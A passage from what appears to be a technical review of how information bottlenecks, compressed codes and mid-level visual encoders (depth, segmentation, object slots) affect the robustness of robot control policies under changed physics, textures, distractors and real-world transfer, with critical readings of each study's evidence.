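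In the second set of tests, an adversary searched for the small changes that would most hurt a four-legged robot's performance. It altered either the robot's physical state at one moment or its observations at every step. Policies with fewer bits kept more of their return under both attacks. With 3 bits or more, the attacks on the physical state flipped the robot over. Eysenbach and colleagues do not claim that compression is the best defence, and they did not compare it with methods designed to resist such attacks.

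In the third set of experiments, they made the same robot heavier or the ground more slippery. They used larger changes than earlier studies had, because ordinary reinforcement learning already coped with the smaller ones. Moving from 3 bits to 0.3 bits made the policy more tolerant of these changes but reduced its normal performance somewhat, and they think this loss is probably unavoidable. The test didn't include ordinary VIB, so it can't show whether the compressed policies needed the predictor, and the cautious behaviour that comes with it, to outperform an uncompressed one.

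### Compression and changed physics

Lu, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Dynamics Generalization via Information Bottleneck in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested a VIB on changed physics without such a predictor. They noticed that a large penalty on information at the start of training prevents the policy from learning, because the encoder has not yet learned which information is useful. They therefore started with no penalty and gradually raised its weight, β, so that the encoder learned the task before it learned to discard information.

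In CartPole, a policy moves a cart left or right to balance a pole and earns up to 200 points. Lu and colleagues trained policies with push forces from 7 to 13 and pole lengths from 0.45 to 0.55, then tested them with forces from 1 to 40 and lengths from 0.1 to 1.7. The ordinary policy failed at most of the new lengths, while the compressed one succeeded across almost the whole test range. The compressed policy also earned more than 195 points at forces of 80 and 160 combined with lengths of up to 6.8.

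The gains from compression were smaller for more complicated bodies. For HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the policies were trained with torso densities from 750 to 1,000 and tested from 50 to 2,000. Both the compressed and the ordinary policy lost performance outside the training range, but the compressed one did better at most settings, particularly with light torsos. For Humanoid, which has 17 actuators, the experiments varied the mass and the damping of the joints. The best compressed policy received about 30% more reward than the ordinary one on unfamiliar settings.

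The benefit depended on the amount of compression. In CartPole, the policy succeeded in more new settings as β increased, but the number then fell sharply. Lu and colleagues appear to have chosen the best β using the test settings, which an engineer facing an unknown shift couldn't do. Their 30% is therefore closer to what compression could achieve with ideal tuning than to what a user should expect.

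It isn't obvious why limiting the policy's input should help with a new pole length, since the input contains no nuisance factor like wall colour. Lu and colleagues attribute the gain to the policy no longer memorising its training observations. Alternatively, training with a noisy code may teach the policy to recover from its own small mistakes, which would also help when the pole behaves unexpectedly. Training another policy with the same amount of noise but no penalty would help distinguish the two explanations.

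### Distracting backgrounds

For a policy that acts on images, a moving background is a harder test than heavier legs. The VIB penalizes a bit about the robot and a bit about the background equally, and the reward determines which it keeps. In *DRIBO*, Fan and Li (2022) try to penalize only irrelevant bits. They make two randomly altered versions of each image sequence, usually by cropping, and assume that both contain everything the task requires. Under that assumption, anything that appears in only one version is irrelevant.

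Their encoder produces a code for each version, z₁ and z₂, and minimises

−I(z₁; z₂ | previous code and action) + β × D

The first term rewards information that the two codes share beyond what the past already provides. D is the KL divergence between the encoder's distributions for the two versions, averaged over both directions, and it penalises differences between the codes. At the same time, a policy learns from the code by ordinary reinforcement learning.

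Fan and Li trained simulated robots in front of videos of people arranging flowers, then tested them in front of other kinds of video. After 880,000 steps, their method's average return was 25% higher than the second-best method's, and up to 51% higher on individual tasks. Removing D while keeping the rest of the training the same lowered the return substantially. Training on sequences of 32 images also worked better than training on shorter ones, so some of the advantage over methods that use one or three images probably comes from memory and prediction.

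The reasoning behind the method doesn't fully explain this success. Cropping leaves most of the background in place, so both versions show nearly the same video. The method's definition treats this shared video as relevant, and the first term encourages the encoder to record it. Yet maps of the encoder's attention highlight the robot's body. The reward may have helped direct the encoder there, and because the training videos already varied, the policy could learn to ignore backgrounds. The test measures transfer from one kind of distracting video to others, which is easier than transfer from a plain background.

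Results were more mixed on Procgen, a set of 16 video games in which policies train on 200 levels and are tested on new ones. Fan and Li compared DRIBO with IDAAC, which uses an adversarial objective to remove features specific to particular levels. DRIBO scored higher in nine games, including Heist (7.7 against 3.5) and BossFight (12.0 against 9.8), but far lower in Plunder (5.8 against 23.3) and BigFish (10.9 against 18.5). Fan and Li think the weakness arises in games whose layout stays fixed during a run. DRIBO estimates shared information by treating codes from different moments as unrelated, which may keep the encoder from recording a layout that the policy needs throughout.

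A discrete bottleneck restricts the encoder's output to a fixed list of K codes, so each code carries at most log₂ K bits. Four codes, each from a list of 16, carry at most 16 bits in total. Unlike the VIB penalty, which limits an average, this limit holds for every observation and needs no noise. The bottleneck can also make the policy's input exactly invariant to some changes. If a new background changes the encoder's internal values only slightly, the nearest code usually stays the same and the policy receives an identical input, whereas a continuous z would shift a little.

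Like the thresholds in segmentation networks, a discrete code has the disadvantage that a tiny change in an image near a boundary can switch the output. It therefore replaces many small errors with a few abrupt ones. Whether this is better depends on how often the new conditions push an image across a boundary and how much the policy's actions differ between the two sides.

### Whether the gains survive on harder tasks

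In these studies, the benefit tends to shrink as the task becomes more demanding. Lu and colleagues' compressed policy handled nearly every new cart and pole, but its advantage on the Humanoid was about 30% even with well-chosen compression. In Multiroom, the success rate halved when a third room was added, although the other methods failed completely there. The tasks also differ in other ways, so neither comparison isolates the effect of difficulty. One reason to expect this pattern is that a harder task requires more information about the scene, so less can be discarded before performance suffers.

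Pacelli and Majumdar's ball-catching robot only had to find its own position, because the ball always landed in the same place. A household robot may have to locate an unfamiliar cup among other objects and notice if someone moves it. Moving the target was the most damaging event in LIBERO-MAX, and a policy trained to use few bits might be slower to detect this. Under RPC, the unexpected movement would take many bits to encode, but using them would be worthwhile if the reward depends on it.

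The 2026 benchmarks can't settle the question because they lack matched policies with and without a bottleneck. ACT and π0.5 in *Colosseum V2* also learned the tasks from demonstrations rather than by trial and error. Demonstrations supply the correct action for each observation, as the first term of the original VIB objective requires, so compression can work there without an advantage estimate or a critic.

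## Experiments with compression in imitation learning

In reinforcement learning, a policy acts during training and receives less reward when a cue leads it to act badly. Imitation learning lacks this check. Its simplest form, behaviour cloning, only trains the policy to match the expert's recorded actions, so the policy can learn to rely on any cue that predicts the expert's next action, whether or not the expert used it.

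Suppose a car records ten images per second while its driver waits 30 seconds at a red light. The driver stays put in the first 299 images and pulls away in the last. A policy that stays put whenever the car is stationary matches 99.7% of these actions but never leaves the junction. Training could still teach the policy to use the light, but the light adds only about 0.03 bits of information per image about the right action. Reinforcement learning would expose the mistake, since a stationary car gets no reward for progress.

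A policy can also use the scene as a shortcut and ignore the instruction. In *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small policy called CoRP on LIBERO with and without the instruction. In three of LIBERO's four groups of tasks, success fell by at most 11.2 percentage points without it, because the objects on the table usually reveal which of the recorded tasks to do. In the fourth group, LIBERO-Goal, all ten tasks share one scene, and success fell from 95.8% to 9.2%, about what guessing would give. On RoboTwin 2.0, which has 50 simulated tasks for two-armed robots, the policy did slightly better without instructions (78.5% against 75.8%). As with ACT in *Colosseum V2*, success that doesn't depend on the instruction would not carry over to new instructions.

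### A penalty on the combined features

Bai, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Latent Redundancy in Behavior Cloning*, added an information penalty to ten existing designs for imitation. Each design encodes the camera images, the robot's joint readings and any instruction separately, then joins the results into one vector x. A further network turns x into z, and the policy predicts the action from z. Training minimises

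squared error of the action + β × estimated I(x; z)

The penalty comes after the inputs are joined, so one term covers them all, and it works even with a frozen image encoder. The estimate comes from a network that learns to tell true pairs of x and z from shuffled ones, as in Pacelli and Majumdar's work.

This penalty probably discourages detail in z, but it doesn't translate into a limit like Eysenbach and colleagues' 0.3 bits per step. The network that produces z adds no noise, so z is an exact function of x, and for continuous features the true mutual information between them is generally infinite. The estimate being penalized stays finite because it reflects how well the scoring network can match each z to its x.

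Bai and colleagues compared six image encoders on 14 tasks from CortexBench, a collection of simulated tasks that includes dexterous hands, robot arms and walking bodies. The penalty raised average success by 1.3 to 4.7 points. On LIBERO, it raised the average success of four policies by 4.2 to 8.9 points, and the best of them went from 48.2% to 53.8%.

Some of the smaller gains may be luck. The researchers chose β separately for different tasks and policies, while the ordinary policy had only one setting, β = 0. If the average of three training runs varies by about 2 points between repetitions, the best of three settings will on average beat a single one by about 1.7 points even if the penalty does nothing. On CortexBench they also reported each run's best result during training, though they did this for both versions. The LIBERO results come from the end of training and are more convincing.

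The simulated tests involved no shift beyond the usual variation between episodes. Only the test on a physical arm went further, requiring a vision-language-action model called CogACT to put objects into bowls in combinations missing from its 800 demonstrations. The version with the penalty did better on most tasks, including unseen combinations, but each task had only ten trials. Bai and colleagues list robustness to changes in environment and task as underexplored.

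### A limit on the number of tokens

CoRP instead restricts its input by reducing the number of image tokens. Its image encoder divides each camera view into 256 patches and encodes each patch as a token, a vector of numbers. A second network, the resampler, replaces these with 48 new tokens, each a weighted combination of the originals. The instruction influences the weights, so the new tokens for "put the bowl on the stove" and "open the drawer" can draw on different parts of the same image.

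Chen and colleagues compared this limit with a VIB penalty on every visual token. They trained four versions, with and without each restriction.

| Visual input | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long | Average success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 256 tokens per view | 89.6% | 99.6% | 55.8% | 87.6% | 83.2% |
| All tokens, with VIB | 87.8% | 99.4% | 33.6% | 90.2% | 77.8% |
| 48 tokens per view | 98.2% | 99.4% | 95.8% | 94.4% | 97.0% |
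| 48 tokens, with VIB | 87.8% | 99.2% | 33.0% | 83.6% | 75.9% |

The token limit raised average success by 13.8 points, 10 of which came from LIBERO-Goal. The penalty lowered the average in both cases, again mainly because success fell on LIBERO-Goal.

Limiting the number of tokens only loosely limits the information they carry. Each CoRP token has 768 numbers, so 48 tokens hold 36,864 numbers per view. At 16 bits per number, they could carry about 590,000 bits, which is more than enough to include details such as the colour of the walls. The limit does force the network to combine patches, and the instruction can influence how it combines them. The VIB penalty leaves the number of tokens unchanged but applies to every distinction they encode, including distinctions that depend on the instruction.

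To test this explanation, the researchers kept the image fixed, replaced the instruction and measured how much the visual tokens changed. The relative change was 5.4% with all tokens, 49.7% with 48 tokens, and 13.6% with 48 tokens and the penalty. They conclude that the penalty suppresses the visual detail that a particular instruction requires.

The visual tokens could safely lose some information about the instruction, because CoRP also receives it through separate language tokens that bypass the penalty. But the fall in success suggests that the policy also lost visual detail it needed. With all tokens and the penalty, a classifier could still identify the LIBERO-Goal task from the visual part of the network 99.9% of the time, yet the policy succeeded in only 33.6% of trials. With 48 tokens and the penalty, the classifier's accuracy was 69.6%, so in that version the penalty also removed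 information about which task to do.

The experiment is weaker evidence against variational penalties in general because it used only one penalty weight and one training run per version. Bai and colleagues tuned the weight and saw success on LIBERO-Goal rise by 6 to 11 points. Their ordinary policies also had more room to improve, with at most 76% success on those tasks.

The comparison also doesn't show that fewer tokens are better in themselves, because in the version with all tokens the instruction rescales each patch token directly instead of guiding a choice among patches. Testing a version with 256 instruction-guided combinations would separate the benefit of selection from the benefit of using fewer tokens.

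Of the four versions, the policy with 48 tokens had the highest training loss but succeeded most often. One would expect this if the other three had learned shortcuts, relying on details that helped only on the recordings.

Compression also depends on the information the encoder provides. When Chen and colleagues froze the image encoder, average success fell from 97.0% to 77.2%, and a separate network predicted the recorded actions much less accurately from the visual tokens. In Mallak and Maalouf's driving study, however, frozen features did well in unfamiliar places. Both results can be right because LIBERO's test scenes resemble its training scenes, so fine detail specific to those scenes helps the policy. Because of that similarity, CoRP's results on LIBERO provide little evidence about distribution shift.

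### A bottleneck inside the action decoder

Some policies already receive a small input and process it in a very large network. DP3, for example, turns a cloud of 3D points into a vector of 64 or 128 numbers, then generates actions with a decoder of about 250 million parameters. The decoder is a diffusion model, which starts with random numbers and removes noise step by step until a sequence of actions remains.

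Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Information Filtering via Variational Regularization for Robot Manipulation*, suspected that the decoder's wide middle layers add noise of their own. They switched off some of these layers' features in trained policies and ran 10,000 trials for each setting. On three of four tasks, success rose even when they removed an entire block of features. On the fourth, pulling an object with a stick, removing the block lowered success.

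They then placed a VIB after the noisy layers and gave it the scene vector, the robot's state and the current denoising step as context. With one type of decoder, average success rose from 56.6% to 63.8% on RoboTwin 2.0 and by about 5 points on two other benchmarks. With the bottleneck, removing the whole block lowered success instead of raising it, which suggests that the remaining features were more useful. On a real robot stacking cups, success rose from 73.3% to 86.7%, a difference of two trials out of 15. All these tests used ordinary conditions.

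A comparison on the four tasks suggests the opposite of the CoRP result. The ordinary policy averaged 63.8%. Narrowing the middle layers, a hard limit, reduced this to 55.8%, while the variational bottleneck, a soft limit, raised it to 71.6%, or 66.4% without the context. Context may therefore matter more than whether the limit is hard or soft, although narrowing a layer also reduces how much the network can compute.

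Context cannot fully explain why the penalty failed in CoRP, because CoRP's 48 tokens already depended on the instruction. The placement of the penalty may help explain the failure. In one version of the diffusion decoder, other connections carry features around the bottleneck, so the policy still has usable information if the penalty removes too much. In CoRP, all image information has to pass through the penalised tokens. The bypass makes the penalty safer to use, but a nuisance factor can also reach the action through it, so such a bottleneck can improve a policy without making it invariant to any nuisance factor.

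### Compressing video features under real shifts

In *IronMan*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested compression under changed conditions. Their policy, also called IronMan, uses features from a large video model trained to predict future frames. To generate realistic frames, such a model must represent textures, shadows and reflections, few of which the robot needs. The researchers argue that a policy given all this detail can learn to rely on shortcuts such as lighting or background.

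IronMan first uses learned queries to summarise the video features across space and time. A variational information bottleneck (VIB) then turns the summaries into tokens, which are noisy during training and replaced by their means in use. The policy receives these along with the robot's own state, which bypasses the bottleneck. The researchers trained on ordinary LIBERO demonstrations and tested on LIBERO-Plus, with and without each part of the bottleneck.

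| Change in LIBERO-Plus | Neither part | Penalty only | Summary only | Both | Gain from adding the penalty to the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise | 61.3% | 61.7% | 64.2% | 78.3% | 14.1 points |
| Camera position | 49.8% | 56.0% | 54.7% | 64.4% | 9.7 points |
| Lighting | 87.0% | 83.1% | 85.2% | 93.4% | 8.2 points |
| Object layout | 82.9% | 82.0% | 82.8% | 83.7% | 0.9 points |
| Background texture | 63.3% | 65.5% | 63.9% | 64.4% | 0.5 points |
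| Robot's starting pose | 77.1% | 73.6% | 75.9% | 75.9% | 0.0 points |
| Instruction | 93.2% | 90.8% | 93.4% | 92.7% | −0.7 points |
| Overall | 73.4% | 73.2% | 74.3% | 79.1% | 4.8 points |

The last two versions have the same design and training data but differ in whether β is zero. The other 2026 benchmarks lack such a matched pair. With 10,030 trials per version, chance variation between trials cannot explain the 4.8-point gap, though variation between training runs might explain part of it.

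The gains only partly fit the theory. The penalty barely helped with background texture, a typical nuisance factor, and helped most under sensor noise. As with Lu and colleagues' compressed policies, the gain under sensor noise could come from training with noise rather than from discarding information. At β = 0, training can reduce the noise to almost zero, so a comparison with that setting cannot separate the two explanations.

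The penalty did not help overall when applied to the raw video tokens, much as it failed on CoRP's full set of patches. One possible reason is that many tokens contain the same information, such as the brightness of the room. If 256 tokens each carry it with independent noise, the policy can average them and reduce the noise by a factor of 16. A penalty on each token therefore leaves much of this nuisance factor recoverable, but averaging cannot help recover information found in only one token, such as the exact edge of a cup.

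IronMan also outperformed the best rival policy in the comparison by 10.4 points on LIBERO-Plus. Without either part of the bottleneck, it was still 4.7 points ahead, so the bottleneck accounts for only 5.7 points of the lead. Intermediate values worked best for the number of tokens, their size, and the penalty weight. The researchers tested these values on LIBERO-Plus itself, so IronMan's 79.1% result is somewhat optimistic if those tests guided their final settings.

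IronMan still usually failed under harder shifts. After training in clean RoboTwin scenes, it succeeded 79.4% of the time in clean scenes but 12.1% of the time in scenes with random clutter, textures and lighting. CoRP reached 73.4% in randomised scenes, but its training included 25,000 demonstrations recorded in such scenes.

On real robots, IronMan's average score over three tasks fell from 91.1 out of 100 to 56.7 when the researchers changed the tabletop texture, and to 66.1 when they rearranged the objects. FastWAM, another policy built on a video model, fell from 67.2 to 6.4 with the new texture. IronMan lost less than FastWAM, but its 34-point drop shows that compression had not made it invariant to tabletop texture.

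### A code for later correction

A bottleneck can also make a policy easier to correct after imitation. Yu, Lei and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Action Residuals*, train a policy from demonstrations and fit a VIB to the features on which it bases its actions. The resulting code z usually has 8, 16 or 32 numbers. They then freeze the policy and use reinforcement learning to train a small network that adjusts the code:

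new z = z + λ × correction

Here λ sets the size of the correction. A decoder turns the new code back into features, and the frozen policy produces the action.

The small code makes trial and error more efficient. Suppose the policy plans 12 steps at a time, with seven motor values per step. Correcting the actions directly would mean choosing 84 numbers, and random changes to them would make the arm shake. Changing a code of 16 numbers adjusts the whole sequence, and the frozen policy tends to keep the movement close to what it learned from the demonstrations. After a few hours of practice on real robots, the average success rate on four tasks was 33.7 percentage points higher than with the original policies.

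This gain comes from practice with a reward, so it is not evidence of zero-shot transfer. The method also assumes that the demonstrations already contain the necessary movements and that the policy mainly uses them at the wrong time or in the wrong situation. Yu and colleagues describe their bottleneck as "more of a regularizer than an invariance guarantee". Their design supports this, because the network that chooses the correction receives the full image features as well as z. Background changes can therefore still affect the robot's actions.

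### Restricting what the demonstrator knows

All these methods restrict the policy without changing the demonstrations. *Blindfolded Experts Generalize Better* (2025) proposes hiding some information about the task from the person or program that demonstrates it. The demonstrator then has to explore, and the policy learns to imitate that exploration.

A robot might have to find a tool in one of eight closed drawers. If the demonstrator knows where the tool is, they open the right drawer immediately. A policy can match these demonstrations by memorising which drawer holds the tool in each training room, but this does not help in a new room. If nothing visible reveals the right drawer there, the policy's first choice will be correct one time in eight. A demonstrator who does not know where the tool is opens the drawers in turn. A policy that copies this search needs 4.5 attempts on average,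 but it finds the tool in any room.

The theoretical analysis in *Blindfolded Experts* concerns the gap between performance on demonstrated tasks and on new ones. It finds that this gap scales with

√(I / m)

where I measures the information about the task that is available to the demonstrator, and m is the number of demonstrated tasks. Reducing the information to a quarter therefore has the same effect on this expression as demonstrating four times as many tasks. In experiments with a real robot that inserted pegs and with video games from Procgen, policies that imitated blindfolded experts generalised better to unseen tasks than policies that imitated fully informed ones.

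The approach has drawbacks that the formula doesn't include. Searching takes longer than going straight to the answer, and the policy needs memory to avoid opening the same drawer twice. The demonstrator must also be able to discover the hidden information by acting. If a person doesn't know whether the instruction means the red cup or the blue one, picking one up won't help unless someone tells them whether they chose correctly.

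Blindfolding also does not restrict the policy's own input. If every demonstration takes place in front of a white wall, the policy can still learn to depend on the wall, even if the demonstrator knew very little.

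## Experiments with depth, surface, segmentation and object inputs

A designer can choose more directly which details the encoder keeps by training it on a standard computer vision task, such as estimating distances or labelling objects, instead of penalising information.

### What each encoder keeps

| Encoder's output | Keeps | Discards |
|---|---|---|
| Depth map | Distance to the surface at each pixel | Colour, printed patterns, what an object is |
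| Surface normals | Direction each surface faces | Colour, distance |
| Texture edges | Lines where the brightness changes sharply | Distance, the exact colours on each side |
| Occlusion edges | Outlines where one surface hides another | Painted patterns, exact distances |
| Semantic segmentation | Class of each pixel, such as "cup" | Colour, distance, the border between two touching cups |

Each output has its own weaknesses. If a flat wall fills a robot's view, the wall's surface normals are the same at 3 metres as at 30 centimetres, so the robot cannot use them to decide when to stop. Texture edges include the pattern on wallpaper, so redecorating a room changes them.

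The table describes finished maps, but in the main experiments the policy receives the encoder's internal features, from which a further network could produce the map. Training on depth favours features that contain depth, but does not strongly penalise features that also contain colour. The features can also hold a lot of information. In the robot-arm tests of *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations*, the policy receives 16 × 16 × 8 = 2,048 features instead of 64 × 64 × 3 = 12,288 pixel values. At 32 bits per feature and 8 bits per pixel value, this is about 66,000 bits instead of 98,000.

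The same paper distinguishes two ways such features can help. First, they can make the task easier to learn. A robot that must stop half a metre from an obstacle needs only one comparison if it has a depth map, whereas a policy that takes pixels as input must first learn to recognise a nearby wall however it is painted. Second, they can make training and test inputs more alike, since a white wall and a brick wall at the same distance have nearly the same depth map. The first effect should make the policy learn faster or succeed more often in the training environment, and the second should reduce the gap between training and test performance.

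### Navigation in unseen buildings

*Mid-Level Visual Representations Improve Generalization and Sample Efficiency for Learning Visuomotor Policies* (Sax, Emi and colleagues, 2018) used reinforcement learning to train simulated robots inside scans of real buildings, then tested them in different buildings. The robots had to find a wooden crate, explore as much floor as possible, or travel to given coordinates while avoiding obstacles. For the crate task, the training space covered 40 square metres and the test space 416.

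They compared 20 frozen encoders, each trained on a different vision problem with the same 4 million indoor images and the same network design. One baseline learned from scratch, training its own encoder on pixels along with the policy. Another was blind, receiving the same fixed image at every step, so its reward showed how much a robot could earn through habit alone. Sax and colleagues scored each policy as

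relative reward = (reward − minimum reward) / (blind reward − minimum reward)

In the test buildings, policies trained from scratch rarely scored above 1, the score of a blind policy, although the researchers had tuned the training settings for them. On every task, several policies with frozen encoders did significantly better than those trained from scratch.

A fuller version of the study, *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019), shows that easier learning cannot explain the advantage of mid-level features in new buildings. After training in only four buildings, a policy trained from scratch and one using features for surface curvature earned similar rewards in those buildings, so both had learned the training task equally well. In new buildings, success weighted by path length (SPL) was 0.46 from scratch and 0.65 with the curvature features. SPL scores a failed run as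 0 and a successful one as the shortest possible distance divided by the distance travelled.

A test in a second simulator, based on the video game Doom, also suggests that frozen encoders help by making test inputs more similar to training inputs. When the training textures varied little, only policies with frozen encoders coped with new wall textures. This advantage disappeared when Sax and colleagues added training textures that resembled the test textures.

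Appearance may not fully explain the benefit, however. When targets were farther away than any in training, SPL fell from 0.84 to 0.56 with curvature features and from 0.70 to 0.33 for the policy trained from scratch. Longer routes do not change how walls look, so the features may also have helped the policy learn a more general way to navigate.

### Choosing features for a task, or for any task

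Encoders trained to estimate distance were best for exploration, and encoders trained to recognize objects were best for finding the crate. *Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* compares them over ten training runs per encoder. On the crate task, the average reward was 1.0 with distance features, 4.2 with object classification and 6.6 with semantic segmentation. On exploration, it was 5.3 with distance features and 4.2 with object classification. The distance encoder's training did not require it to distinguish the crate from other large boxes, and robots using it tended to miss the crate unless they were almost touching it.

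The best features for travelling to target coordinates were those for 3D keypoints, surface normals and curvature. The encoders' rankings on the three tasks were essentially uncorrelated (coefficients between −0.09 and 0.15), although all three tasks involve moving through the same kind of building.

An engineer who doesn't know the future task could give the policy several encoders. In principle, more inputs slow learning, so Sax and colleagues look for a small set in which every encoder left out has a close substitute. They measure closeness by how well features trained for one vision problem transfer to another. For a given set size, their method finds the set that minimises the largest distance from any omitted encoder to its nearest substitute.

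Suppose the distance between depth and surface normals is 1, between normals and object classes 4, and between depth and object classes 5. The best single choice is normals, which leaves object classes 4 away. The best pair is object classes with either depth or normals, which leaves the remaining encoder 1 away. The method therefore picks one geometric and one semantic encoder without using any information about the robot's task.

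For travelling to coordinates, the selected sets of two, three and four encoders had SPLs of 0.73, 0.73 and 0.75, compared with 0.76 for the best single encoder. The single encoder selected by this method was an autoencoder, which learns to compress and reconstruct images, and its SPL was only 0.58. Careful selection mattered less on some tasks. On the crate task, four selected encoders had a relative reward of 2.4, and random sets of four averaged 1.9. On exploration, random sets of two or three did slightly better than the selected ones, probably because most of the available encoders were geometric.

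When the best of 20 encoders is picked by its test reward, that reward overstates what an engineer should expect from an encoder chosen in advance. The general finding is better supported, because Sax and colleagues corrected for the number of comparisons and repeated their tests in nine more buildings. Rewards there correlated with those in the main test building at 0.93 for finding the crate and 0.85 for exploration.

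### Robot arms and new textures

Those tasks needed only three actions: turn left, turn right and move forward. *Robust Policies via Mid-Level Visual Representations* extends the approach to a simulated arm with continuous movements. In Reach, the arm moves its gripper to a marked point. In Push, it slides a cube there, and in Pick and Place it lifts the cube and carries it. Each policy had 50 steps and one camera. The researchers trained it in a standard scene, then changed the colours of the table, floor or background.

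They also trained a pixel policy with domain randomisation, using random colours that did not overlap with the test colours. The results for Reach were:

| Policy | Success in training | Success with new textures |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels | 100% | 4% |
| Pixels with domain randomisation | 70% | 20% |
| Mid-level features | Near 100% | Near 100% |

In the first row, the policy learned its task perfectly but could not transfer it. Randomisation helped a little under the new textures but made the task harder to learn. The paper's introduction uses these figures to illustrate what happens when tasks become more difficult, but Reach is the easiest of the three tasks, and the project's web page calls a similar example relatively simple.

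The paper reports that pixel policies had a 0% success rate on Pick and Place, with or without randomisation, even in the training scene. The mid-level policy's success on this task is therefore evidence that it learned more easily. The results can't be used to compare robustness, because the pixel policies already failed without any distribution shift.

The encoders came from the same family as those in the navigation study and had learned from indoor scenes that looked quite different from the arm's table, so the researchers first fine-tuned them on images from the simulator. This gave them an advantage over the pixel policies, because the encoders had learned to interpret the arm's surroundings before policy training began, while the pixel policies had to learn this from rewards alone.

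How much this affects the comparison depends on the fine-tuning images. If they showed only the standard scene, the test colours were as new to the encoder as to the pixel policy, and the main advantage was the extra supervision. If they showed many colours, the encoder had its own form of domain randomisation, and the experiment would be a useful but different comparison, between learning invariance before control and learning both together. According to a footnote, the researchers trained the encoders for the results in the table from scratch instead of fine-tuning them. That removes the benefit of earlier weights but not of supervision on a vision problem.

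The researchers argue that the purpose of their method is to train the encoder and the policy separately. An encoder can learn invariance from a large fixed set of images, and engineers can reuse it for other policies. Domain randomisation makes the policy learn invariance through trial and error, and requires designers to list the relevant variations and build them into the simulator. A fairer test would train the pixel policy's encoder on the same simulator images before training the policy, perhaps by having the encoder learn to reconstruct them.

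### From one simulated building to real ones

The researchers chose navigation for their test on a physical robot because simulated contact forces are inaccurate, so an arm's failures might have come from those inaccuracies instead of from vision. They took policies from the earlier navigation study, each trained in a single simulated building, and ran them on a wheeled TurtleBot in real buildings with no further training. The robot had to reach given coordinates within 400 steps using a colour camera and its own estimate of its movement, without a depth sensor.

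In 594 runs on the robot, policies with mid-level features transferred better than those trained on pixels. The paper's summary of results reports a success rate at least 30 percentage points higher for the mid-level features. The fine-tuning problem does not affect this comparison, because the encoders were not trained on data from the test buildings or the arm simulator.

The encoders, however, had learned from millions of real indoor images. Moving from a simulator to a real corridor therefore brought them closer to familiar conditions, while it was a large shift for a policy trained only on simulated pixels. The result shows that an engineer can make a policy more robust by using an encoder trained on a large set of images, but it gives little indication of how the robot would cope in a place unlike those images, such as a forest.

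### One vector per object

Depth and segmentation maps describe a scene pixel by pixel. An object-centric encoder instead summarises it as a few vectors, called slots, each ideally describing one object. A policy could then use the slots for the gripper and the cup and ignore the slot for the tablecloth.

A common design divides the image into patches, describes each patch with a vector, and makes the slots compete for the patches. Each slot gives each patch a score for how well they match. The share of a patch that goes to slot i is

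share of slot i = exp(score of slot i) / sum over all slots of exp(score)

If two slots have scores of 2 and 0 for a patch, the first slot gets 88% of the patch and the second gets 12%. The encoder then updates each slot using its share of the patches, and repeats the process. It learns to do this without object labels, by reconstructing the patch vectors from the slots. Because there are few slots, the reconstruction is better when each slot groups patches that belong together.

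*Spotlighting Task-Relevant Features* (Chapin, Machado and colleagues, 2026) compared such encoders with five others that describe an image by patches or by a single vector. All the encoders stayed frozen while a policy learned from demonstrations. DINOSAUR* adds ten slots to DINOv2, a general-purpose image encoder, and was trained to form them on everyday photographs, while DINOSAUR-Rob* was trained on robot videos. The simulated tasks came from MetaWorld, a set of tabletop tasks for one arm. The real-world tasks were stacking bowls in a pan, putting a screwdriver in a drawer, putting cans in a bin and placing plates in a rack.

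| Encoder | Vectors per image | Simulation: distractors | Simulation: textures | Simulation: lighting | Real: distractors | Real: textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R3M | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| VC-1 | 1 | 6% | 0% | 23% | 3% | 2% |
| ResNet-50 | 49 | 4% | 0% | 22% | 15% | 10% |
| DINOv2 | 196 | 39% | 27% | 52% | 6% | 8% |
| Theia | 196 | 65% | 28% | 48% | 6% | 8% |
| DINOSAUR* | 10 | 21% | 48% | 71% | 27% | 29% |
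| DINOSAUR-Rob* | 10 | 46% | 36% | 65% | 37% | 44% |

Slots clearly helped with new textures and lighting, but Theia did much better with distractors, so the two methods had similar average success rates over the three simulated shifts, 49% for DINOSAUR-Rob* and 47% for Theia. The evidence for slots is stronger on the real robot, where each figure comes from 48 trials and chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference between 27% and 6%. In normal conditions, the ResNet-50 policy did about as well as DINOSAUR-Rob*, which succeeded 56% of the time, so success in the training conditions would have been a poor guide to robustness.

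Compared with training on everyday photographs, training on robot videos raised success in both real tests and with simulated distractors, but lowered it under new textures and lighting in simulation.

Another encoder used a segmentation model to find the objects and DINOv2 to describe them. It also gave the policies ten vectors, but they failed to learn even the normal tasks. Chapin and colleagues had left out the objects' positions so that the vectors described only appearance. They attribute the failure partly to this omission, since an arm cannot pick up a cup without knowing where it is, and partly to masks that changed from one image to the next.

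### When objects outnumber slots

Distractors caused problems because the encoder can merge several objects into one slot. It has to do this when a scene contains more objects than slots, and the vector for the gripper may then include features of a new toy. The policy then receives a description of the gripper that it never encountered in training. This is worse than adding an irrelevant input, because it corrupts information the policy needs.

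The number of slots can be changed without retraining the encoder, so Chapin and colleagues varied the width of the bottleneck and trained a new policy for each number of slots. DINOSAUR-Rob* succeeded in 34% of simulated trials with distractors when it used 4 slots and in 60% when it used 20. But success in normal scenes fell from 76% with 10 slots to about 61% with 20, probably because the extra slots split single objects into parts and gave the policy more vectors to process.

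Widening the bottleneck from 10 slots to 20 therefore lowered performance by about 15 points in normal scenes and raised it by about 14 with distractors, so it would help overall only if distractors were present more than about half the time. The exact break-even point is uncertain because the 46% for 10 slots with distractors has a reported spread of 14 points either way, but the direction of the tradeoff is still informative.

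### Whether a narrower input explains the gains

As with the frozen features in Mallak and Maalouf's driving study, these gains could come from the encoder's extra training or larger network rather than the narrower input.

*Does Computer Vision Matter for Action?* (Zhou, Krähenbühl and Koltun, 2019) shows that intermediate representations can help a policy that still receives the original image. The study gave driving policies the image together with maps of depth, segmentation, motion and surface colour (with the effects of lighting removed). The policies learned by imitating the autopilot in the video game Grand Theft Auto V and then drove in parts of the game world they had never visited. Perfect maps from the game roughly doubled the success rate. Depth and segmentation helped most. Surface colour helped less, although it should be invariant to the time of day.

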